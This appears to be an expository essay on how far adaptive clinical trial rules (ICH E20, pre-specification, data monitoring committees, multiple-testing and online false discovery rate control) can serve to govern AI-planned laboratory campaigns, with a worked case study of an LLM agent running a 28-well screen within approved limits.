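# Limits of the Clinical Trial Analogy for Governing AI-Planned Experimental Campaigns

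## How adaptive trials are governed and how AI campaigns run

An adaptive trial is a clinical trial that may change as its data accumulate, in ways its designers planned beforehand. It may stop early, drop one of the treatments or enrol more patients than first intended. An AI-planned campaign is a series of experiments in which an AI system, the planner, uses the results so far to choose each next experiment. The experiments might test battery materials, enzymes or chemical reactions, and the series might run to thousands of rounds.

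In both adaptive trials and AI-planned campaigns, each result affects which experiment comes next, and so which further results anyone will see. Medical statisticians and regulators have worked on the problems this causes for decades, and they address them with rules written in advance and outsiders who monitor the data. Adaptive trials are therefore an obvious model for governing AI-planned campaigns, though only a partial one. A trial compares a few treatments chosen by people, measures a fixed outcome in human participants, and takes months or years. A campaign may add new hypotheses as it goes, finish a round in hours or minutes, and usually involves no human participants.

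### A trial with two doses

Suppose a company has a drug for high blood pressure. Earlier studies suggest that it works but leave two plausible doses, and the company wants to settle which to sell. As the sponsor, it plans a trial with three arms, which are the treatments or doses being compared: a low dose, a high dose and a placebo as the control. The endpoint, the outcome used to judge the trial, is the fall in blood pressure after twelve weeks. Each arm starts with 100 patients. When those 300 have finished, there is an interim analysis, an analysis of the data before the trial's planned end. One dose is then dropped, and 100 new patients join each of the two remaining arms.

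Research on human participants needs approval from an ethics review board (in the United States, an institutional review board). Before the first patient enrols, the board weighs the risks to patients and checks what the consent form tells them. The sponsor also writes down the design, the rule for dropping a dose and the final analysis in advance, which is called pre-specification. During the trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know which treatment each patient is taking, and the sponsor does not know how the arms are doing.

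Someone still has to see the interim data, or no dose could be dropped. Statisticians from outside the company analyze the data and report to a data monitoring committee, an independent group that reviews a trial's interim results and advises whether to continue, change or stop it. Suppose the high dose has done better. The committee recommends continuing with it, and a few designated people at the company, separate from the team that runs the trial, close the low-dose arm without seeing the numbers. The committee also looks after patients' safety, which can conflict with a simple rule for choosing a dose. If both doses lower blood pressure equally well but the higher one damages the kidneys, a rule based on blood pressure alone may lead to the wrong dose, so a sensible plan lets the committee depart from the rule.

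At the end, the statisticians compare the surviving dose with placebo, using patients from both stages. An ordinary statistical test would make too many Type I errors here, meaning it would too often find an effect when there is none. Suppose the drug does nothing at either dose. One dose will still look better at the interim analysis by luck, and the final comparison will include those same lucky results. A test designed to give a false positive 2.5% of the time will give one about 4% of the time if the statisticians analyze the surviving dose as though it had been the only one from the beginning. In a design this simple, they can easily correct the problem by requiring the surviving dose to beat placebo by about 2.17 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96.

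The trial also tends to overestimate the drug's benefit. If the two doses are equally good, the interim estimate for whichever dose is leading will overstate its advantage over placebo by about 0.4 of a standard error on average. Adding the second-stage data reduces this bias but does not remove it.

### The draft international guideline

The main current text on such designs is *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), published by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which medicines regulators and the drug industry agree on common technical rules, wrote it. *E20* uses a trial much like the one above, with two doses and an interim choice between them, as a running example.

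It defines an adaptive design as one that allows "prospectively planned modifications" in response to what the trial's own participants have shown by an interim analysis. "Prospectively planned" means that the protocol, the trial's governing document, sets out the possible changes before the trial starts. A trial does not count as adaptive merely because a data monitoring committee sees something unexpected and proposes an amendment, or because the trial changes solely in response to results from another study.

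ICH discusses five kinds of planned change: stopping early, changing the number of patients, narrowing the patient population, selecting among treatments, and changing the odds that a new patient is assigned to each arm. The last, response-adaptive randomisation, comes closest to what an AI planner does. Each new patient is more likely to be assigned to whichever arm has had better outcomes so far, so the trial changes more or less continuously as results come in.

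Regulators are wary of changing patients' odds of receiving the drug during a trial. The FDA draft explains that patients who enrol late may be healthier than those who enrolled early, for reasons unrelated to the drug. If the late patients are also more likely to receive the drug, it will look effective when it isn't. One remedy ICH offers is to change the odds at only one or a few interim analyses. The rest of the draft is similarly cautious. It mainly covers confirmatory trials, which are meant to establish that a treatment works, and it says sponsors should generally limit the number and complexity of adaptations in these trials and justify the ones they keep.

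E20 is still draft guidance. ICH endorsed the draft for public consultation on 25 June 2025. The FDA issued it in September 2025, marked "Not for implementation", and asked for comments by 1 December in its Federal Register (2025) notice. In comments to the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the Association of Clinical Research Organizations welcomed the draft and called the absence of an international guideline a hurdle for innovative research. Drug companies and European industry groups complained that justifying an adaptive design seemed to take more effort than justifying an ordinary one, as Eglovitch reported in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (2026).

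The ICH Assembly, which adopts final guidelines, met in June 2026. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* (2026) lists only one final text from that meeting, an annex on good clinical practice, so E20 was still a draft at that point. According to GMP Publishing, a publisher for the drug industry, the Assembly met again in Prague on 17 and 18 November 2026 and announced, "among other things", that it had adopted a guideline on stability testing. Whether it also adopted E20 is unconfirmed.

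### One cycle of an AI-planned campaign

A cycle is one round of choosing an experiment, running it and updating on the result. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sets out a research plan for Scientist AI, a system that might choose the experiments. It is intended as a safer alternative to AI agents that pursue goals of their own. Scientist AI would be non-agentic, meaning it would be built to predict and explain, with no goals of its own about what happens in the world. It would combine a world model, which generates theories that could explain the observed data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions and attaches a probability to each answer.

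Bengio and colleagues argue that probabilistic predictions of this sort are enough to design good experiments, without an agent that learns by maximizing rewards. Predictions can guide the choice of experiment through a standard statistical quantity, the expected information gain of each experiment.

The cycle begins with a probability distribution over theories. Write $\theta$ for a theory and $D$ for the data so far, so that $p(\theta \mid D)$ is the probability the planner currently gives that theory. For a possible experiment $x$, each theory implies probabilities for the possible results $y$. The expected information gain is

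$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) = H\big(p(\theta \mid D)\big) - \mathbb{E}_{y}\Big(H\big(p(\theta \mid D, x, y)\big)\Big)$$

where $H(p) = -\sum_\theta p(\theta)\log_2 p(\theta)$ is the entropy of the distribution, a measure of how unsure the planner is. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{y}$ stands for an average over the results the experiment might give, each weighted by how likely the planner thinks it. In words: take the planner's uncertainty about the theories now, and subtract the uncertainty it expects to have left once the result is in. The planner favours experiments for which the difference is large.

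After the experiment comes the update, by Bayes' rule:

$$p(\theta \mid D, x, y) \propto p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)$$

Theories that made the actual result likely gain probability and the others lose it. The next cycle starts from the new distribution.

In an invented example, a catalyst keeps losing its activity, and the planner thinks it equally likely that an impurity in the feed is poisoning it or that heat is damaging it. One possible experiment is to purify the feed. The catalyst would then have a 90% chance of lasting if the impurity theory is right and a 10% chance if the heat theory is right. The expected information gain is about 0.53 bits, out of an initial uncertainty of one bit, which is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Another possible experiment has a 50% chance of success under either theory. Its outcome is unpredictable, but its expected information gain is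 zero bits because no result would favour one theory over the other.

So the planner proposes purifying the feed. The catalyst lasts, and the probability of the impurity theory rises from 50% to 90%. Repeating the experiment would now yield an expected gain of only about 0.21 bits of information, so the planner will choose a more informative experiment if it has one.

A person could do all this on paper for two theories and two experiments, but real campaigns have too many possible experiments to list or score. Ten ingredients at ten concentrations each make ten billion recipes, even at a single temperature. A practical planner therefore samples candidate experiments, using a procedure that makes informative ones more likely to come up. The experiment it chooses is good but not guaranteed to be the best, and the same planner might choose differently if it started again from the same data.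 Anyone who wants to check the choice afterwards needs a record of the planner's probabilities and random draws as well as the laboratory results.

The list of theories may not be fixed either. The hypothesis space is the set of explanations or candidates that a search can consider, and it is open if new ones can be added during the search. A world model that generates theories can make it open. The blood pressure trial, by contrast, drops one of its three arms but does not add a fourth dose midway in response to the data.

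Many planners optimize for something other than information. A planner searching for the strongest alloy may score experiments by how much each is likely to improve on the best alloy so far, and use theories only to find such improvements. It still follows the same loop of choosing an experiment, running it and updating on the result.

Planners also differ in what happens between choosing an experiment and getting its result. Scientist AI explains the world from observations and does not act in it. For research, Bengio and colleagues present it as a tool for human scientists, who run the experiments themselves. A chemist who reads a proposal can decline it, postpone it, or ask a colleague whether two of the solvents should be mixed.

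In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments and automated equipment runs them, so a proposed experiment goes ahead unless somebody has built in a stop. The laboratory may set approved limits on materials, methods, quantities and budget, within which the planner may act without further approval. This resembles one of the precautions that Bengio and colleagues list for AI agents in general, which is to narrow the range of actions open to them. Their other suggestions include confining a system's knowledge to one specialised field and letting it plan only a short way ahead. A planner with knowledge of polymer coatings and control of a single coating machine is much narrower than the general-purpose agents that worry them most. But it still acts on its own plans, so a chemist who arrives in the morning may be reading about experiments that ran overnight.

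### The argument from analogy

The case for treating a campaign like a trial starts with the arithmetic, which doesn't depend on medicine. The increase from 2.5% to 4% would be the same with two useless alloys instead of two useless doses. With two hundred alloys, luck would contribute more to the leader's results at the halfway point. Whenever a person or program picks the best-looking candidate from noisy data and then counts the same data as evidence for it, the evidence looks stronger than it is.

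A drug company wants its drug to work. A company with an AI planner wants discoveries, and may also want to show customers that the planner makes them. The people who have to rely on the result, such as regulators, buyers or other scientists, see the finished claim but little of the work that led to it. They may be able to repeat the successful experiment, which is often far cheaper in a laboratory than in a hospital. It is harder to repeat the whole search to learn what was left untried and how many failures came before the success.

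The analogy is attractive mainly because trial safeguards require very little trust in the person who designed the trial, or understanding of how that person thinks. A data monitoring committee can monitor a trial without knowing why the sponsor believes in the high dose. A rule written beforehand binds honest and dishonest companies alike. Nobody can yet fully inspect the reasoning of a large AI system, so safeguards that don't depend on such inspection are desirable for an AI planner.

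A Bayesian statistician could object to the part about arithmetic. A planner that updates by Bayes' rule needs no separate correction for how it chose its experiments, because the rule gives the same probabilities whether an experiment was picked in advance or in response to earlier results. On this view, the correction from 1.96 to 2.17 fixes a problem in frequentist statistics that a Bayesian planner doesn't have.

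The objection is sound, but it assumes that the planner's starting probabilities were reasonable, that its theories describe the experiments correctly, and that the true explanation is among them. Outsiders have no particular reason to accept any of these assumptions. Regulators do not accept them from drug companies either. The FDA draft applies the same principles to Bayesian and non-Bayesian adaptive trials, including the need to limit false conclusions and protect the trial's integrity. So the objection changes what a correction might look like but does not solve the outsiders' problem.

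The analogy establishes that trials and campaigns have a problem in common, but it is weaker support for applying every trial safeguard to campaigns. Each safeguard works for a different reason, and a campaign may resemble a trial in most respects yet lack the one condition that a particular safeguard depends on.

ICH notes in the FDA draft that adaptive designs may be a poor choice for clinical trials in which participants enrol quickly relative to the time it takes to assess the endpoint. If every patient joins within six months and the endpoint is survival at two years, the interim results arrive after the last patient has started treatment, so dropping a dose then spares hardly anyone. The trial is still sound, but adapting is useful only when results arrive in time to affect remaining decisions. A campaign meets that condition automatically if its planner waits for each result before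 choosing the next experiment.

The same test applies to every other safeguard. It requires identifying what the safeguard does in a trial and the condition that makes it work there. The safeguard transfers to AI-planned campaigns if that condition also holds for them. Otherwise, copying it achieves little, and the campaigns need another way to do what it did in the trial.

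## Fixing the plan before the data arrive

The sponsor of the blood pressure trial fixes the doses, the rule for dropping one and the final test in advance, so a statistician can work out how often the trial would lead to a false claim that the drug works. She simulates many thousands of trials in which the drug does nothing, applies the rule and test to each, and counts how many end with that claim. She can do this only because the plan leads from any set of data to a definite decision. If the sponsor planned to decide only after seeing the results, she would have no rule to apply to the simulated data.

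To set the threshold, the statistician needs to know the list of doses but not the rule for choosing between them. The threshold of 2.17 standard errors assumes that the trial always keeps the better-looking dose. If the committee keeps the other dose because the better-looking one damages the kidneys, false positives become rarer, since chance favored that dose less in the first half. No way of choosing between the two doses can push the false positive rate above 2.5%, as long as at most one goes forward and nothing else changes.

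A written plan also keeps a company from reinterpreting a trial to suit its results. If blood pressure barely changes but patients report fewer headaches, the company cannot present the study as a successful headache trial. *Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance, calls a hypothesis formed to explain results already in hand a "postdiction". Public registration before the experiment lets reviewers tell a postdiction from a prediction.

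Reviewers also need a written plan to approve. Without one, an ethics review board cannot weigh the risks of the doses the sponsor will use, and a regulator cannot object to a flawed test.

### What E20 asks for, and what industry thinks of it

In the FDA draft, ICH asks sponsors to specify and justify the number and timing of interim analyses, the type of adaptation, the statistical methods for interim and final results, the "anticipated rule" for adapting, and the steps that will protect the trial's integrity. If an interim analysis will select a treatment or a group of patients, the sponsor should also specify every candidate estimand.

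An estimand is the exact effect that a trial aims to estimate. In the blood pressure trial, one estimand might be the difference between the high-dose and placebo groups in the average fall in blood pressure after twelve weeks, among everyone who enrolled, including patients who stopped taking their tablets. The low dose needs its own estimand. Each estimand must be clinically relevant, so a sponsor can't add trivial effects in case the trial fails to show the important ones.

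To limit adaptations, ICH asks sponsors who plan several to first discuss whether another exploratory trial would better answer the open questions. Running a series of separate trials, rather than one trial with many adaptations, gives people more time to think about each set of results before they design the next study.

The word "anticipated" allows for departures from the rule. ICH generally recommends statistical methods that stay valid if the committee departs from it for a good reason, such as an unexpected safety problem, and asks sponsors to outline beforehand what might justify a departure. If the method requires the committee to follow the rule strictly, the protocol should record that.

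Berry Consultants (2025), a firm of trial statisticians, found this too loose. They counted 25 uses of "anticipated" in the draft and noted that nobody would call one-to-one randomisation an "anticipated" feature of an ordinary trial. In their view, a committee must be free to override a rule to protect patients, but doing so is a deviation from the design. They also warned that methods which allow for many possible decisions can be so conservative that a trial needs more patients. With two doses, the flexibility requires no extra patients, because the 2.17 threshold already allows for the choice most likely to produce a false positive. A design that might also change the sample size or the patient population would need more patients to allow for those changes.

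Most of industry's complaints concern the burden the draft would impose. In EMA's *Overview of comments received* (2026), the European Federation of Pharmaceutical Industries and Associations (EFPIA) calls the draft's demands for justification repetitive and suggests that trials without adaptive elements may be what needs justifying. Without an interim analysis, a trial can run to its end before anyone learns that it should have stopped early. EFPIA also objects to requests for simulations and documentation even for group sequential designs, which statisticians understand well and which only allow a trial to stop at planned points.

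Berry Consultants object to the general limit on the number and complexity of adaptations. They fear that a regulator could use it to reject a trial for having too many interim analyses, regardless of context. Part of EFPIA's submission repeats Berry Consultants' text almost word for word, so the two are not fully independent. Eglovitch reported that the Association of Clinical Research Organizations asked for the effort of comparing candidate designs to be proportionate to the scale and impact of the adaptation, particularly for small and mid-sized companies.

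These commenters design, run or pay for adaptive trials, so they have an interest in lighter rules. Their complaint still matters for AI-planned campaigns. If one choice between two doses requires a simulation report and a meeting with regulators, requiring the same for every choice in a campaign of several thousand cycles would halt the campaign. A workable version would have to cover a whole campaign with one approval and reserve the heaviest paperwork for campaigns whose hazards or claims justify it.

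### Four things to fix in advance

The plan for the blood pressure trial contains four different kinds of commitment:

- the list of options, here the low dose and the high dose;
- the rule for choosing among them, which is to keep the dose with the larger fall in blood pressure unless safety argues against it;
- the limits on action, such as no more than 500 patients and no dose above the high one;
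- the standard for a successful claim, which is that the surviving dose beats placebo by 2.17 standard errors after twelve weeks.

Nobody can write the list in advance if the planner can invent new options. A laboratory can sometimes define a space of options without listing each one, such as every recipe that combines ten named ingredients at ten concentrations. But the planner might propose an eleventh ingredient, or a new explanation for why a catalyst fails, and these would fall outside that space. Without a complete list, the statistician can no longer use the shortcut that let her ignore the rule.

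The standard for a claim survives, and a campaign can often apply it more cleanly than a trial can. Suppose a planner searches however it likes and settles on one coating as tougher than the current product. The laboratory makes fresh batches and tests them against a threshold that it wrote down before the search began. If the coating is really no better, the test can have a false positive rate of 2.5% whatever the planner did to find it, because luck in the search data does not carry over to the new batches. (Testing many finalists this way brings the problem of multiple testing back.)

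Trials could work like this too, but patients are scarce. In the blood pressure trial, ignoring the first stage would halve the data on the surviving dose and increase the standard error by about 40%. A laboratory that can make another batch within days has much less reason to count the search data as evidence.

The data collected after the plan is fixed must provide new evidence. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) deals with studies whose subjects are AI systems. Critics argued in 2023 that preregistration, meaning pre-specification in a public or time-stamped record, is of little use when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. The paper replies that expense used to discourage researchers from trying version after version, so cheap experiments make preregistration more necessary. It concedes that researchers can still explore widely and then preregister only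 the version that worked. Fresh batches would expose a coating that scored best by luck, but running the same AI model again on the same prompt may only repeat what the search already found.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes a way around this for research in which a large language model (LLM) analyzes the data. P-hacking means trying one analysis after another until one gives the desired answer. Researchers would develop their procedure with today's models, then commit to it and name which future models would qualify to run the confirmatory analysis. The first of those to be released would run it, and the researchers could not have tuned their procedure to that model because it did not exist when they committed.

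In the paper's experiments, this reduced p-hacking. Four of the six models released after the preregistration still had at least one configuration that would have produced the hacked result, but the researchers had given up the chance to look for it. The paper recommends that autonomous AI scientists make the same commitment whenever they use an LLM for an analysis. The method does not help with physical measurements, where the equivalent of trying another configuration is trying another batch or instrument.

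### A 28-well screen on one approval

The rule for choosing experiments is harder to fix in a useful way. If a planner scores experiments by expected information gain, its rule is a formula, and anyone with a full record of the campaign can recompute its choice. If the planner is a large language model, its rule consists of a prompt and the model's numerical weights. A laboratory can freeze both, which prevents anyone from quietly changing the model mid-campaign. But a reviewer can learn little from the prompt about which experiment will come next, and can't work it out by reading the weights.

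Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, tried such a planner on a real instrument. A language model chose the next measurement using the objective, the results so far and the remaining budget. They gave it no formula for this choice, and its general instructions did not mention the experiment's chemistry or any strategy for it. The safeguard was the approved limits, which software outside the model enforced.

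The experiment screened ways of oxidising a simple compound, p-toluidine, into an azo dye, a reaction chemists already knew. The AI agent proposed the screen and chemists reviewed it. The screen covered six oxidant systems at four strengths each, plus four controls, in 28 small wells on one plate. People prepared every well by hand. The agent's job was then to choose a well, have an instrument inject a sample from it, interpret the result and choose again. The instrument separates a mixture and identifies its components by mass and by the light they absorb.

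The agent drafted the campaign's terms from a researcher's request. Before the campaign could start, the researcher had to approve its objective, the metric for comparing wells, the measurement method, the injection volume, the maximum number of injections and the wells that the agent could use. The researcher also had to switch on the agent's permission to act. The agent could then work within these limits without further approval. Its longest stretch without a message from the researcher lasted 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which it submitted 13 wells and analyzed 16 results.

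The agent made 465 tool calls, which are requests to other software, in the main record of the campaign. Automatic checks refused or deferred 12 of them, all in the first 52 minutes:

| Reason for refusal | Number |
|---|---|
| The agent repeated an identical request | 3 |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 |
| The campaign already existed | 2 |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 |
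| The instrument's queue was full | 1 |
| The researcher had not yet enabled the agent to act | 1 |

Only the last of these concerned the agent's authority. The others kept it from wasting injections, colliding with other users or creating a second set of limits. None of the 12 involved an unapproved method, a forbidden well or an exhausted budget, so the live campaign did not test whether those limits would stop an attempt to cross them.

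The screen produced usable data from 26 wells. Potassium permanganate at the highest strength gave the most product, and the agent correctly flagged the two wells where the sample transfer had failed. Three organic chemists agreed with the agent's identification of the product, and the team later confirmed it with a sample they had synthesised separately. The metric in the agent's instructions was a mass-spectrometry ratio, but the published comparison of wells uses an ultraviolet reading that the team calibrated after the campaign. In a clinical trial that would count as a change of endpoint, although here both measures ranked the same well first.

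Liu and colleagues replayed the stored data to learn how the agent chose what to measure when it could not measure everything. A simulated instrument released the result for a well only after the agent, running on Claude Opus 5, had selected it. This resembles the simulations that ICH asks sponsors for when they are needed to understand how an adaptive design will behave. Such simulations let reviewers observe a rule's choices many times, even if they cannot read the rule itself.

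The agent found the best well in two of three runs with four injections, and in all 14 runs with eight or more. It typically reached that well at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. But those 14 runs were spread over six injection budgets, with at most three runs at each, and a planner that succeeds half the time has a one in eight chance of succeeding in three out of three runs. All the runs used the same plate, and Liu and colleagues did not compare the agent with simpler informed strategies.

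The budget also changed how the agent searched. In a single run with 28 injections, enough for the whole plate, it worked through the wells in order and did not reach the best one until its 21st injection. If this pattern holds, the budget helps determine how the agent chooses wells, so a reviewer who approves a larger budget may also be approving a different search.

This is a small study of one instrument, one known reaction and one physical campaign. The team ran each condition in a single well, without replicates, so an error in any well could affect the ranking. They never used the emergency stop during the campaign. The software checks controlled which requests reached the instrument but could not detect whether a proposed experiment was dangerous, which mattered little while people were making all the samples.

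### Changing the limits midway

About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for every well to be measured and raised the injection limit from 20 to 30. The software had no procedure for amending an approved campaign, so the change went straight into the campaign record. Although the agent could not change its own limits, a person could change them without formal approval.

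A trial sponsor who wants to enrol more patients than planned writes a protocol amendment, a dated document that sets out the change and the reason for it. The ethics review board normally has to approve the amendment before anyone acts on it, unless patients are in immediate danger. Even after approval, a statistical question remains, because the original error calculation did not allow for the change.

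It matters whether the person who asks for more data has seen the results. ICH recommends that sponsors use blinded data when they revise a trial's size to suit, for example, the natural variation in blood pressure, and that they write the rule down first. Outsiders can then be more confident that the treatment effect did not influence the new size. The researcher in Liu and colleagues' study could see the results, which appeared in a project room shared with the agent, and the agent had made 11 injections before the campaign began.

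This change was harmless. Measuring every well left no chance to stop when the results looked good, and the campaign finished after 20 injections, within its original limit. But the researcher could have changed the plan in the same way to prolong a disappointing search until something turned up. The change also altered what the campaign could show. The agent still chose the order of measurements and which wells to repeat, but it no longer decided which wells to skip, so the team needed the replays.

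A campaign could use the amendment procedure almost unchanged. The record would keep the old limit beside the new one, with the reason for the change, the approver's name and which results that person had seen. Amending the plan to allow a few more routine measurements might take a minute. Adding a new class of chemicals would warrant a new review by someone other than the person who wants the results.

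### Approving a range of changes in advance

Makers of medical AI have a similar problem with models that nobody can interpret. A company that sells software that reads lung scans will want to retrain it on new scans, and a significant change normally requires another application to the FDA. Under a predetermined change control plan, the company describes future changes in its original application, and the FDA reviews them with the device.

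The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides such a plan into three parts. The first describes the changes, the second sets out how the company will develop, test and release them, including the results a new version must achieve, and the third assesses the benefits and risks. The FDA issued the current version of this guidance in August 2025.

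The FDA recommends that a company plan a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. The company might plan to retrain a model on more data of the same kind, or to accept images from another make of scanner. The changes have to stay within the device's intended use. If the software will update itself, the FDA suggests that the company limit how far automatic updates can go.

The FDA approves the test that a future model will have to pass, because the model doesn't exist yet and can't be inspected. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. The new version had to meet the same pre-specified standards for sensitivity and specificity as the original, so reviewers did not have to predict how retraining would change the weights. Its developers tested it on data from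 patients not included in training and checked that it did no worse than the old version in subgroups of patients.

An AI-planned campaign can use the same division, leaving the search open and fixing the test in advance. But the comparison has limits. Developers can test a diagnostic model on stored scans from patients with established diagnoses before the model affects anyone's care. A planner looking for a new catalyst has no known answers to check against, and its choice of experiment takes effect as soon as the equipment runs it. A standard for claims doesn't prevent an experiment from starting a fire, so the campaign also needs limits on what the planner can do.

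Device makers also have less freedom than Liu and colleagues' researcher to change what the regulator approved. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission. If a company departs from the plan, its device would generally be "adulterated and misbranded" under US law, and the FDA can even seize it.

These plans are a promising model, but few companies have used them so far. Eglovitch (2026) reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found them for only 43 of 794 AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. Of those plans, 72% reported all four elements the researchers looked for. The first plan dates from the third quarter of 2023, so novelty may explain part of the low number, but Dabek and colleagues concluded that unidentified barriers remain.

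### How wide the limits should be

If a laboratory lets its planner use any polymer in any common solvent, it has approved almost anything, and an outsider learns very little from the approval. If it permits only six familiar polymers in water, the approval is more informative, but the planner may be unable to make the discovery that justified the campaign. Regulators of medical AI face the same difficulty. Under the European Union's AI Act, changes that a company defined in advance do not require a new assessment, but according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be.

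The objection is weaker where experiments can be novel without being hazardous. A laboratory can set strict limits on toxicity, temperature and quantity and still leave billions of recipes open. The objection still has some force, because two ingredients that are harmless alone can be dangerous together, and some of the most interesting materials may lie outside the limits.

For those cases, the limits can widen in stages. Drug development already works this way. ICH expects a sponsor to have studied a wider range of doses in earlier trials before testing two in a confirmatory trial. The FDA similarly accepts that more comprehensive testing may support a broader set of changes to a device. A coating campaign might begin with six polymers and 50 small samples. If the equipment works as expected and the planner's predictions are accurate, a reviewer could add another family of polymers, and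 later larger batches. Each extension would be an amendment with its own reasons and approval.

A planner that behaves well within narrow limits may not do so within wider ones. In the replays by Liu and colleagues, the same agent switched from a targeted search to working slowly through the plate when its budget grew, although only one run used the largest budget. A reviewer should therefore test the planner under the proposed limits before granting them, in simulation where possible. Even if a laboratory has good reasons to let its planner try more coatings, it should not lower the toughness required for a successful claim.

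## Controlling false findings when hypotheses keep arriving

A toughness threshold protects a buyer reasonably well when a laboratory tests one coating, but less well when it tests many. If a laboratory tests 100 coatings that are no better than the current product, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, about five will pass. The laboratory can then announce these as discoveries without lowering its threshold. Clinical trials have the same problem on a smaller scale, and their statisticians deal with it by counting in advance how many chances a trial will have to produce a false positive.

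### Dividing a fixed allowance

For $m$ independent tests of treatments that do nothing, each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is

$$1-(1-0.05)^m$$

If there are no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive in independent tests at the 5% level is about 23% for five tests and 99.4% for 100. A sponsor who compares five doses with placebo can prevent this increase by testing each dose at the 1% level. The chance of any false positive then stays at or below 5%, even though the comparisons share a placebo group and so are not independent.

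Repeated looks at a single comparison use up the allowance too. If statisticians test a useless drug five times, adding another fifth of the patients each time, and declare success the first time the result reaches the 5% level, they will do so in about 14% of trials. With ten looks, they will do so in about 19%. The inflation is smaller than for separate tests because each look includes the patients from earlier looks. To keep the total at 5% over five looks, the statisticians could use a level of about 1.6% each time, or they could require a difference of more than 4.5 standard errors at the first look and keep a level of about 4% for the last.

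Changing a trial's size partway through can also increase false findings. According to the FDA draft, the Type I error rate can more than double if a sponsor adjusts the number of patients based on the interim treatment effect and then analyzes the trial in the ordinary way.

These corrections depend on knowing how many comparisons and looks there will be. Those numbers are harder to predict in a platform trial, which keeps running and adds treatments as they become available. Robertson, Wason and colleagues (2022), in *Online error control for platform trials*, simulated trials of 20 ineffective treatments, each tested at the 2.5% level. Without a correction, the chance of at least one false positive was as high as 40%. A sponsor can guess the largest number of treatments the trial will ever include and divide the false-positive allowance by that number. If it guesses 100 but tests only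 20, four fifths of the allowance goes unused.

Statisticians disagree about whether a trial that tests several unrelated drugs needs a joint correction for multiple testing. The case for correction is stronger in an AI-planned campaign, because one organisation runs all the tests and picks which results to announce.

### Ten thousand hypotheses

If a campaign tests 10,000 hypotheses and 1% of them are true, there are 100 true effects to find. Tests with 80% power would detect 80 of them. A 5% false positive rate would also produce 495 false positives from the 9,900 false hypotheses, so 86% of the campaign's findings would be false.

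The same test would be more reliable in a field where more of the hypotheses are true. If half the drugs in 1,000 trials worked, it would give 400 true positives and 25 false ones, so only about 6% of the positive results would be false. The usual error level works as well as it does partly because most drugs that reach a large trial have already survived years of research.

A Bayesian planner could account for the low odds that any one hypothesis is true. If it initially gave each hypothesis a 1% chance of being true, a positive result would raise that to only 14%, and the planner would not announce a discovery. If it started at 10%, the same result would raise the chance to 64%. Outsiders can seldom tell which starting probability was right.

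Robertson, Wason and Ramdas (2022), in *Online multiple hypothesis testing*, found a similar problem in simulations of 1,000 hypotheses. When 1% were true and no correction was applied, 65% of findings were false on average. This is lower than 86% mainly because their false hypotheses had slightly negative effects instead of zero effect, so they passed the test by chance less often.

Repeating the positive experiments greatly reduces the share of findings that are false. One independent repeat leaves 64 true findings and about 25 false ones, so 28% are false. A second leaves 51 true findings and about one false one, or 2%. The two rounds take just 664 extra experiments, because the laboratory retests only positive results. However, each round also loses a fifth of the remaining true findings.

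### Faults that survive repetition

Those figures assume that errors in one round are independent of errors in the next. Suppose 50 of the 495 false positives come from a coloured impurity that the instrument cannot distinguish from the product. These 50 will pass every repeat on that instrument. After two repeats the campaign has about 51 false findings and 51 true ones, so half of its findings are false instead of 2%. A third repeat would raise that proportion, because it would remove some true findings but none of the 50 false ones caused by the impurity.

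*Evidence-Gated Research* (Guo, 2026) simulates a related mistake, treating correlated measurements as independent. Measurements within each cluster had a correlation of 0.95. A candidate with no real advantage passed 73% of the time when the test counted every measurement separately, and 1.3% of the time when it counted each cluster once. In a laboratory, twenty readings from one batch may provide little more evidence than one.

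A useful repeat therefore changes whatever might have caused the error, using fresh material, a different instrument and preferably a different laboratory. Even then, people can repeat a mistaken interpretation, the kind of error that was central to the dispute over the A-Lab, a robotic materials laboratory.

### An error budget that discoveries refill

For a campaign of several thousand cycles, the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of announced findings that are false, is a more practical target than the chance of making any false finding. A 5% target for the false discovery rate accepts, on average, one false finding among 20. Keeping the chance of any false finding at 5% would require the significance level for each test to shrink towards zero, and the campaign would soon be unable to find anything.

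Robertson and colleagues review "online" methods, which control the false discovery rate when hypotheses arrive one by one and nobody knows how many will come. The analyst starts with an allowance for error and uses part of it on each test. Each discovery restores some of the allowance, because a longer list of findings can contain more errors without exceeding the target share.

In one such method, LORD, the analyst announces a finding if its p-value is at or below a level that changes from test to test. (A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if there is no effect.) In an improved version of LORD, the level for test number $t$ is

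$$\alpha_t = w_0\gamma_t + (\alpha-w_0)\,\gamma_{t-\tau_1} + \alpha\sum_{j\ge 2}\gamma_{t-\tau_j}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target false discovery rate, $w_0$ is the starting budget, and the $\gamma$s are a declining series of fractions that sum to one. $\tau_j$ is the number of the test that produced the $j$th discovery, and the term for that discovery applies only to later tests.

With a target of 5%, a starting budget of 2.5% and the fractions 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, the first test has a level of 1.25%. If the first nine tests produce no discoveries, the tenth has a level of 0.023%. A discovery at the tenth test raises the level for the eleventh to about 1.27%. Statisticians normally use fractions that decline more slowly, so that a long run without discoveries lowers the level less.

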